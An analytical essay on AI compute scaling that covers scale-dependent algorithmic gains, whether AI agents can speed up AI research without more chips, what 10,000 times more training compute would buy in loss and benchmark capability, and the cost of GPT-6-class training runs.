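The two transformers have nearly the same α, so the component changes since 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so it falls further behind as models grow. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The saving from using a transformer therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, this saving rose from 7.9x at a fairly high loss to 29x at a lower one.

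Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data also saves more at larger scales. OpenAI's earlier Kaplan rule put too much of any extra compute into model size. The two rules do about equally well at 1e20 FLOP, but the Kaplan rule wastes more and more compute above that.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all these savings to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they took as typical of a notable model in 2023.

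| Change | Compute saved at 1.3e22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352x |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x |
| Everything else, mainly mixture-of-experts designs | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total saving, measured logarithmically. At 1e16 FLOP, the total saving is only about 20x, less than the 32x hardware gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers training small models have gained far less from a decade of algorithmic research than the headline figures suggest.

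The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data (up to 3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.7x), which together could account for most of the difference.

The 3,360x figure is very uncertain. The six-operations rule puts training compute for the largest transformers in the experiments at about 2e17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates over nearly five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction changes the total to 485x or 35,860x. The LSTM's curve may also look worse than it should, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but never did the same for LSTMs.

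An earlier version of the study gave a much larger total but a similar breakdown. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that the same two changes accounted for 91% of the gains at 2e23 FLOP. So the finding that a few scale-dependent changes matter most seems more reliable than any particular total.

### What would be lost if training runs stopped growing

On the fitted curves, going from GPT-4 to a GPT-6-class model would increase the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by another factor of about 35. Anyone measuring progress against LSTMs would count this as an algorithmic gain, even without any new invention. A developer that already uses transformers would get only the usual benefit of more compute.

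Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their saving over ordinary transformers stays at 2x. Some of what was measured as algorithmic progress therefore came from growth in compute, and it would end if compute stopped growing.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the study to estimate how much algorithmic progress would be lost if compute stopped growing. With actual compute growth, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months (roughly 3.3x a year). With compute held at 1e18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months (roughly 1.9x a year).

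The next table shows what this would mean for a forecast. The last column starts from 1.9x a year at constant compute and adds the C^0.39 relationship from the experiments.

| Growth in training compute per year | Effective compute if algorithms improve independently | Effective compute if gains depend on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 13x | 13x |
| 2x | 6.6x | 5x |
| none | 3.3x | 1.9x |

Slower compute growth therefore slows progress more than the usual multiplication implies, though the difference is modest at 2x a year. The 1.9x may be too high for future years. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so without another advance that large, progress at constant compute would be much slower.

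The table could also understate how much depends on scale. Forethought cites two other studies of mixture-of-experts designs, which found savings of 7x at 1e22 FLOP and 20x at 1e20 FLOP. In both studies, the savings grew with compute instead of staying at a constant 2x. But some methods lose their value at larger scales. One paper found that filtering training data helps when compute is limited but eventually does more harm than good as compute grows.

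Smaller runs would also make some new methods harder to discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method introduced in 2019. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew. Layer normalisation, by contrast, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, helped at every size.

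Forethought also sees reasons for optimism. Larger training runs might let researchers find methods that nobody can find today, so estimates based on past progress may be too low or too high. If training compute grows a great deal and then stops growing, researchers could still have many of those methods left to discover.

All of these estimates cover pre-training, and the experiments include no innovations after 2023. They leave out reinforcement learning, which has probably contributed more than any other method since then. Its benefit may also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before there is any success to reinforce. But nobody has measured how the compute it saves changes with model size.

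OpenAI's models offer a rough test of algorithmic progress when compute grows little. In late November 2026, the company published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Most leading models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If pre-training algorithms had improved 3x a year, that alone should have raised effective compute about 20-fold. Either OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5.2 with far less compute than GPT-4, or its pre-training algorithms improved more slowly than 3x a year.

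Pre-training loss improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, when OpenAI returned to larger runs. This evidence is weak, because OpenAI measured the loss on little text, changed its tokenizer between the two models, and hasn't published GPT-5.2's compute.

OpenAI's models became much more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 through post-training, even though training runs hardly grew. This shows that algorithmic gains can continue for years without much growth in training runs. But by OpenAI's figures, its total compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, which gave its researchers far more compute for experiments.

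### Can researchers do without more experiments?

A new method has to go through several steps before it reaches a leading model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs, and merge the best ideas into a main training run. Early tests on small models take little compute, and one is enough if a method's saving is the same at every scale. Otherwise, researchers have to try the method on models of several sizes to see whether the gain grows or disappears.

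*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute the early tests take. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The original transformer took about 4e19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine innovations took almost no FLOP because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result.

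About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible with no more total compute than GPT-2's training used, or with only eight H100s. Barnett concludes from this that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion seems too strong for a leading developer. Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of methods at larger scales. The list also excludes post-training and secret methods at companies like OpenAI. But Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so they may have used more in the past than they needed.

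The experiments are also getting larger. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, that compute grew 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x). By 2028, the median would be about 1e24 FLOP, which is only 1/200,000 of a GPT-6-class run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more research labour can make up for less experiment compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how strongly these companies shifted from labour to compute as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. One input can largely replace the other if σ is above 1, but adding more of one input soon stops helping if σ is below 1.

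The answer depends on what counts as an experiment. In the first version of the model, all research compute is equally useful, however large the leading models are. In the second, progress depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. The last column of this table shows the effect of 100 times more research labour with the other input held constant, assuming that the two inputs start out equally important.

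| Assumption | Estimated σ | Research output with 100 times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| Any compute will do | 2.58 | about 35x |
| Experiments must be near the largest scale | −0.10, effectively zero | no increase |

Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question, because there are only 27 data points, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The fraction itself doesn't matter for σ, but any change in it over time would. This is a particular problem for the second version, where a constant fraction means the number of large experiments never changed.

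The first version uses better data. But adding the size of the leading models to the calculation completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct.

Barnett's figures suggest that scale matters for experiments, but that they don't have to stay near the largest scale. Compute for experiments grew 2.5x a year, while compute for the largest training runs grew 4x to 5x. The two should have grown at the same rate if experiments had to stay near the largest scale. If scale didn't matter at all, researchers would have had less reason to increase the compute they used for experiments, although some of the increase may have come from researchers using the chips they had.

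Whitfill and Wu's model also gives a rough idea of how long progress would last if research input stopped growing:

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, F is the combined research input from labour and compute, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, some effort is wasted when many researchers work at once.

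When research input grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency in this model eventually grows r times as fast, where r = λ/(1 − φ). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on work by Ho and Whitfill. If research input stopped growing and λ were 1, algorithmic progress of 3x a year would slow to about 1.7x a year within 13 to 21 months. If λ were 0.5, the same slowdown would take twice as long. Progress would keep slowing after that but never stop completely.

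### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could keep research input growing even if developers stopped adding chips. By late 2026, they were already doing a substantial share of the work. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

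The agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

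OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one case, a researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named.

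Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show a similar pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress by public models on tasks relevant to AI research. But when models were asked to design a new evaluation, METR's staff judged none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement, and models are hard to train for it because nobody knows quickly whether a choice was good.

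METR also looked for the effect on progress itself during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

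The public cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

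### The case for faster progress on the same chips

The argument for rapid progress is that better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this feedback loop speeds up without any new chips if σ and r are both above 1. Researchers call this a software-only intelligence explosion. The estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, meet the second condition.

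More labour could replace some experiments. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones sooner, and get more information from small models. They could also look for improvements that need little testing, like the nine in Barnett's list that took almost no FLOP. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, has already cut the time to train language models by 1%.

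OpenAI's researchers seem to think agents can replace some compute. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If compute for experiments were the only limit on progress, researchers shouldn't have been willing to give up any. But the question was hypothetical, and their answers might change if they actually lost the compute.

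### Why experiments could still hold AI researchers back

The feedback loop fails if research needs experiments near the scale of the largest models. In that version of Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms don't help, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the leading model by the same factor. Even if a company had a million excellent AI researchers, most of them would be waiting for chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also says that a software-only explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs, but that it is unclear whether they do.

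AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October. At $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, that would rent roughly 30 to 40 GPUs for a full day, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats compute for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. Some models of an intelligence explosion omit some of these bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, and explicitly sets aside shortages of compute for experiments and training.

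Data from both companies show signs of a bottleneck. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive on average, yet progress was only about twice as fast. People often misjudge their own productivity, and the model was new, so its full effect may not have shown up yet. But AI would produce such a gap if it sped up only part of the work. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, similarly argues that if work other than coding originally took half of researchers' time and strictly limits their output, even infinitely fast coding could only double that output.

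Grendel1209 (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, noticed in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. The commenter took this as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. The pattern fits a shortage of compute, but it could also mean that researchers were running larger or better-chosen experiments. In September, OpenAI named compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as agents remove other limits.

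Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. If so, AI research labour may grow more slowly than forecasters assume, even if compute doesn't limit it.

METR's finding is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show what would happen without more chips. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period, though not fast enough to explain the acceleration. It is easier for a large increase in labour to speed up progress when compute is also growing than when it is fixed.

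The effect of a slowdown would also depend on its cause. If a shortage of data or of large sites kept training runs from growing, a developer could use its other chips for experiments and AI researchers. OpenAI had to make a similar shift in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on Astra. Within a week, the compute that its reinforcement learning teams used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed compute went to work on other models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, a developer would have to divide a fixed supply among training, experiments and AI researchers.

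## What would the scale-up buy in capability?

On current measures, scaling up compute from GPT-6 Astra to a GPT-6-class run would by itself add about as much capability as GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Better algorithms and post-training would probably add at least a similar amount over the same years. Both estimates assume that benchmark scores keep rising with compute as they have so far, and neither covers which new abilities would appear.

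### Total effective compute by 2030

Spring 2030 is seven years after GPT-4's release. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve about 2,200-fold in that time. Combined with 10,000 times as much raw compute, this gives about 22 million times GPT-4's effective compute. The total depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, as the low and high rates in this table show.

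| Algorithmic gain per year | Gain over seven years | Effective compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (low end for pre-training) | 17x | 170,000 |
| 3x (central estimate for pre-training) | 2,200x | 22 million |
| 10x (Epoch AI's guess with post-training) | 10 million x | 100 billion |

Multiplying the two factors makes sense only if the algorithmic gains hold at the size of the run, the developer has enough good data to make full use of the extra operations, and both factors refer to the same kind of performance. The factors must also be independent, which they probably aren't.

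Even if all this holds, no one could do a training run with 22 million times GPT-4's compute. Matching the result with GPT-4's methods would take about 4.4e32 FLOP, more than the highest estimate of what latency allows. It would also take about 38 quadrillion tokens, nearly twice the top of Epoch AI's range for the supply of data in 2030.

Raw compute also grew by a factor of 10,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but with only four years of algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, that progress brings the growth in effective compute to a factor of about 800,000. The factor from GPT-4 to a GPT-6-class model in 2030 would be 27 times larger, because it would include seven years of progress.

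### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay combines the same two factors and treats unhobbling, such as giving a model tools, as a further gain that is harder to quantify. He expected effective compute to grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4.

Astra used 43 to 86 times GPT-4's raw compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it had grown about 47-fold by Astra's release, which gives Astra roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. That is an increase of 3.3 to 3.6 orders of magnitude in three and a half years, in line with the 3.5 expected at Aschenbrenner's rate of one a year. The match is weaker confirmation of his rate than it looks, because the calculation assumes a rate of algorithmic progress almost equal to his.

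Aschenbrenner also predicted that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They have done so on questions with definite answers. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The prediction looks less secure for ordinary office work, since Astra scores only 41% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks.

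He called it strikingly plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. There is still a year left for that to happen. OpenAI's agents can complete nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but people still supply most of the ideas.

The effect of unhobbling is easiest to see when the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which carried forward only the notes Astra chose to write. With software that preserved its reasoning between moves, the same model scored up to 99.9%, at a lower cost and with no additional training compute.

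The 10x rate in the table already includes post-training, so adding unhobbling to it counts much of the unhobbling gain twice. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, which is close to the pre-training rate, so he can reasonably add unhobbling as a third term.

### What 10,000 times more compute does to the loss

The best-known estimate of what compute buys in pre-training is the Chinchilla law. With the constants that DeepMind's researchers fitted in 2022, it reads:

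loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the floor, so only the terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D) are reducible. Lu gives the simpler form that follows when a developer divides compute between N and D in the best way:

loss = E + K × C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α + β)

Here C is training compute, K is a constant, E is the floor, and α and β are the exponents on N and D. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, κ is 0.154, so 10,000 times more compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10,000^(−0.154), or about 0.24. Epoch AI researchers refitted DeepMind's data in 2024 and got different constants, which give a κ of 0.178 and a multiplier of 0.19.

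The next table works out the losses for GPT-4's compute and for a GPT-6-class run, using 20 tokens per parameter.

| | DeepMind's constants, 2022 | Refitted constants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Reducible loss at 2e25 FLOP | 0.145 | 0.084 |
| Reducible loss at 2e29 FLOP | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Share of reducible loss left | 25% | 19% |
| Total loss, before and after | 1.84 → 1.73 | 1.90 → 1.83 |

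The scale-up would cut the reducible loss to a quarter or a fifth of its starting value, but the total loss would fall by only 4% to 6% because most of it is irreducible. If algorithms also became 2,200 times as efficient, the reducible loss would fall to about 5% to 7% of its starting value.

These figures extrapolate far beyond DeepMind's experiments, in which the largest models had about 16 billion parameters. A dense GPT-6-class model would have some 2,500 times as many. Other values of the exponent κ give much less encouraging results. The small transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had a κ of 0.093, which would leave 42% of the reducible loss. Lu's example curves use 0.063, which would leave 56%.

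### Why loss doesn't translate directly into abilities

Loss is a logarithm averaged over every token, so even a small fall adds up over a passage. When loss falls from 1.84 to 1.73, the model gives the actual text of a 100-token passage about 50,000 times as much probability. Much of that improvement probably comes from a minority of tokens that require knowledge or reasoning, since the rest are already easy to predict.

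Small improvements in accuracy per step can also greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A steady fall in the error rate per step can therefore look like a new ability to anyone who tracks only the success rate on whole tasks.

Researchers have had some success in predicting such results from smaller models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) forecasts how often a model trained with more compute will solve mathematics and coding problems at least once in k attempts. It tests predictions based on compute, on parameters and tokens, and on the probability that a model gives to a correct reference solution. The predictability of the results depends on k. The method only works on tests where models trained with less compute already solve some problems,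 so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

A very large improvement can look small on existing benchmarks. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, yet many researchers dismissed it because its benchmark scores rose only moderately, as Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. GPT-3 was important because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

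The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is the most intuitive evidence that 10,000 times more compute transforms a model. GPT-2 could write a coherent paragraph, and GPT-4 could pass professional exams. But GPT-4 also had four years of better algorithms and data, and OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. This is also only one comparison, and scaling laws don't imply that the same proportional increase in compute will always produce an equally striking change in what a model can do.

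### OpenAI's record of its own losses

The best direct evidence on how loss relates to ability is in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. It plots the loss of OpenAI's models before post-training, measured on internal code that the models had not seen in training. The unit is log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

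| Log-perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | a later, unnamed model | solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | future models | further abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on this one number, and that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the 0.76 model began to solve them.

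The record fits the view that better pre-training matters, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from compute. Loss fell steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, but post-training improved at the same time. thezvi accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together but doubts that this proves a causal link. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, abilities improved enormously while loss barely changed.

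These losses are hard to convert into effective compute because the floor is unknown. If the Chinchilla exponents apply to this code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take 13 to 19 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.50, and about 125 to 270 times as much with a floor of 0.65. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI doesn't know the floor, and expects that smaller drops in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach it.

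Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because developers use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because it used OpenAI's test set and tokenizer. Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

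### What capability scores say about compute

Epoch AI's capability index includes the effects of post-training, so it comes closer to what users experience. It rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. Epoch AI's scores for five models show that capability follows training compute only loosely.

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 | 126 |
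| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 10 | 138 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | under 10 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 0.5 | 149 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5 with half GPT-4's compute. Comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way is a better way to isolate the effect of compute. The slope Ho and colleagues estimated from Meta's Llama models implies that ten times as much compute adds about 9 points to the index. Using the index's own scores for the smallest and largest models in each Llama generation gives about 12 points on average. GPT-4.5's 11-point lead over GPT-4 fits this range, though better algorithms should also have contributed to it.

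At 9 to 12 points per tenfold increase, 10,000 times more compute would add 36 to 47 points, which would have brought GPT-4's methods to a score of about 162 to 173. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page that compares models, lists 173 as the best score so far. Developers have therefore already gained about as much as the entire scale-up would have given GPT-4, probably with around 1% of the compute.

The rest of the scale-up would add less. A GPT-6-class run is 115 to 230 times the size of Astra's, which would add about 19 to 28 points to the index score. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 24 points above GPT-4. At 14 points a year, a gain of 19 to 28 points takes one and a half to two years. This estimate is rough, because the slopes come from models with far less compute and almost no reinforcement learning. A larger base model might benefit either more or less from reasoning training.

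Compute growth of 4x a year would account for 5 to 7 of the 14 points. If the whole trend continued, the record would reach about 226 by the end of 2030, 100 points above GPT-4. If the record rose by 6 points a year from 2027, it would reach about 194. Nobody knows what a model with either score could do. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in multiples of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but say that this gives little idea of which tasks a model two such gaps ahead could handle.

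METR's time horizons are easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the growth of time horizons to October 2024, around when reasoning models arrived.

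That trend can't be taken literally as far as 2030. Public models already have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and four more years of doubling at this rate would extend that to more than 150 working years for one person. No one could time people on tasks that long to check the result. If doubling slowed to every seven months, roughly the rate before 2024, the horizon would be closer to two working years. These forecasts differ by much more than the likely effect of missing the 10,000-fold target by a factor of two or three.

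Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more cautious. It extrapolates only benchmarks on which models have begun to improve, because performance on such tasks tends to keep rising with scale. Assuming that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, it forecasts that AI will write complex scientific software from a description, help mathematicians formalise proofs, and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols.

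The analysts offered this as a minimum, and in mathematics it turned out to be too low within about a year. One task they said scaling had not yet improved much was proving a substantive new theorem without human help. By late 2026, models were proving major results with far less than 1,000 times the compute. Extrapolating from existing scores can miss abilities that come from new training methods.

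### The argument over diminishing returns

Sceptics argue that the scaling laws themselves show how little models gain from extra compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the exponent for compute in OpenAI's original 2020 scaling laws is only about 0.05, so halving the loss takes roughly a million times more compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* adds that graphs of AI progress usually put cost on a logarithmic axis, so a line that appears to climb steadily may require ten times as much spending for each further step.

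This is correct about how much compute further gains require. Even on Epoch AI's index, where each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of points, the tenth point takes far more compute than the first. But halving the total loss is the wrong target, since the floor may make it impossible. The abilities that OpenAI's models gained between GPT-4 and 2026 came with a drop in loss of only about a sixth. Whether the next drop is worth the money depends on what the resulting model can do, which the exponent doesn't measure.

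In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, by contrast, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. Hooker finds that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. As Dubach (2026) recounts in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also found this pattern across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models.

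The examples are weaker evidence against scaling than they appear from parameter counts alone. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so Llama-3 8B had a 22nd of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its training compute. Falcon was also inefficient for its time. It scores 112 on Epoch AI's index, while Llama 2-70B, which Meta released two months earlier, scores 114 and used less than a quarter of the compute.

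Newer small models beat older large ones because methods improved in the meantime. Compute still helps when the methods are the same. In the Llama 3 family, for example, the 70-billion-parameter model scores 123 and the 8-billion-parameter model scores 116. A developer can usually apply the better methods to a larger model too. Hooker's evidence therefore shows that scale is a poor substitute for good methods, but it shows much less clearly that scale has stopped working.

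Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws reliably forecast pre-training loss, but not what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asks whether passing a particular amount of compute changes a model's risks at all. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, also warns against treating scaling as trivial, but accepts that larger models trained with more compute do get better. Grok 4 illustrates the difficulty of predicting capability from compute, since it used at least two and a half times GPT-5's compute and scored slightly lower.

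### What Astra's scores say about the full scale-up

Astra's training run was less than a hundredth the size of a GPT-6-class run of 2e29 FLOP, yet the model reached the top of two tests designed to be very hard for AI. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-3, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

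Such results came before training reached GPT-6 scale, but more compute may still have contributed to them, because Astra was also OpenAI's largest run. Its smaller predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored 83% on the same mathematics test, so much of the progress on that test came before Astra. OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates the effect of the larger run from that of new methods.

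A test that a model has saturated also can't measure what more compute would add. The two tests suit current training methods particularly well, because software can check the answers and developers can give a model practice on similar problems. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not consider Astra artificial general intelligence.

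Astra has plenty of room to improve on other tests. It scores 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 57% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, even with tools. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65% on the exam. More compute might raise these scores, but so might better training on long tasks, and Astra's record doesn't show which would cost less.

Scale looks hardest to replace for factual knowledge, since Li found no improvement in it at a fixed model size. A dense GPT-6-class model would have about 41 trillion parameters, more than 20 times the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4, and could store far more of the facts in its training data. For many uses, though, a smaller model that can search for the same facts would do nearly as well.

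## Will developers pay for the largest training runs and choose to make them?

A GPT-6-class run on the chips expected in 2028 would use about $36 billion of chip time and need a cluster that would cost around $360 billion to build. The leading developers could probably afford the chip time by 2030, because their compute spending would only need to double each year and it has been tripling or quadrupling. It is less clear that they would choose to. OpenAI put only about 1% to 2% of its 2026 compute budget into the main training run for GPT-6 Astra, and demand for AI services is growing faster than the supply of chips to run them.

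### The price of the run and the price of the cluster

A four-month training run takes up only a small part of a cluster's working life, and the developer can use the same chips the rest of the time to serve customers or run experiments. But someone has to pay for the whole cluster before the run can start. Forecasters therefore quote two very different prices, one for the run's share of the cluster's working life and one for the whole cluster.

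A 2025 estimate assumed that a developer would build its cluster from racks of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chips in 2027 and train the model in 2028. Each rack would do about 1.6e18 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and cost about $12 million, including its share of the data center. At 40% utilisation over four months, a GPT-6-class run would need:

2e29 FLOP ÷ (1.6e18 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 10.4 million seconds) ≈ 30,000 racks

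30,000 racks × $12 million = $360 billion

By similar estimates, using a cluster for three to four months costs about a tenth as much as building it, so that much time would cost $36 billion here. The table compares these costs with those for Astra and for the 400,000-GPU successor Huang announced, assuming the successor's run lasts as long as Astra's.

| Run | Building the cluster | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
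| GPT-6 Astra | $6–11 billion | $0.5–1 billion |
| Astra's successor | $22–46 billion | $2–4 billion |
| GPT-6-class run, 2028 | about $360 billion | about $36 billion |

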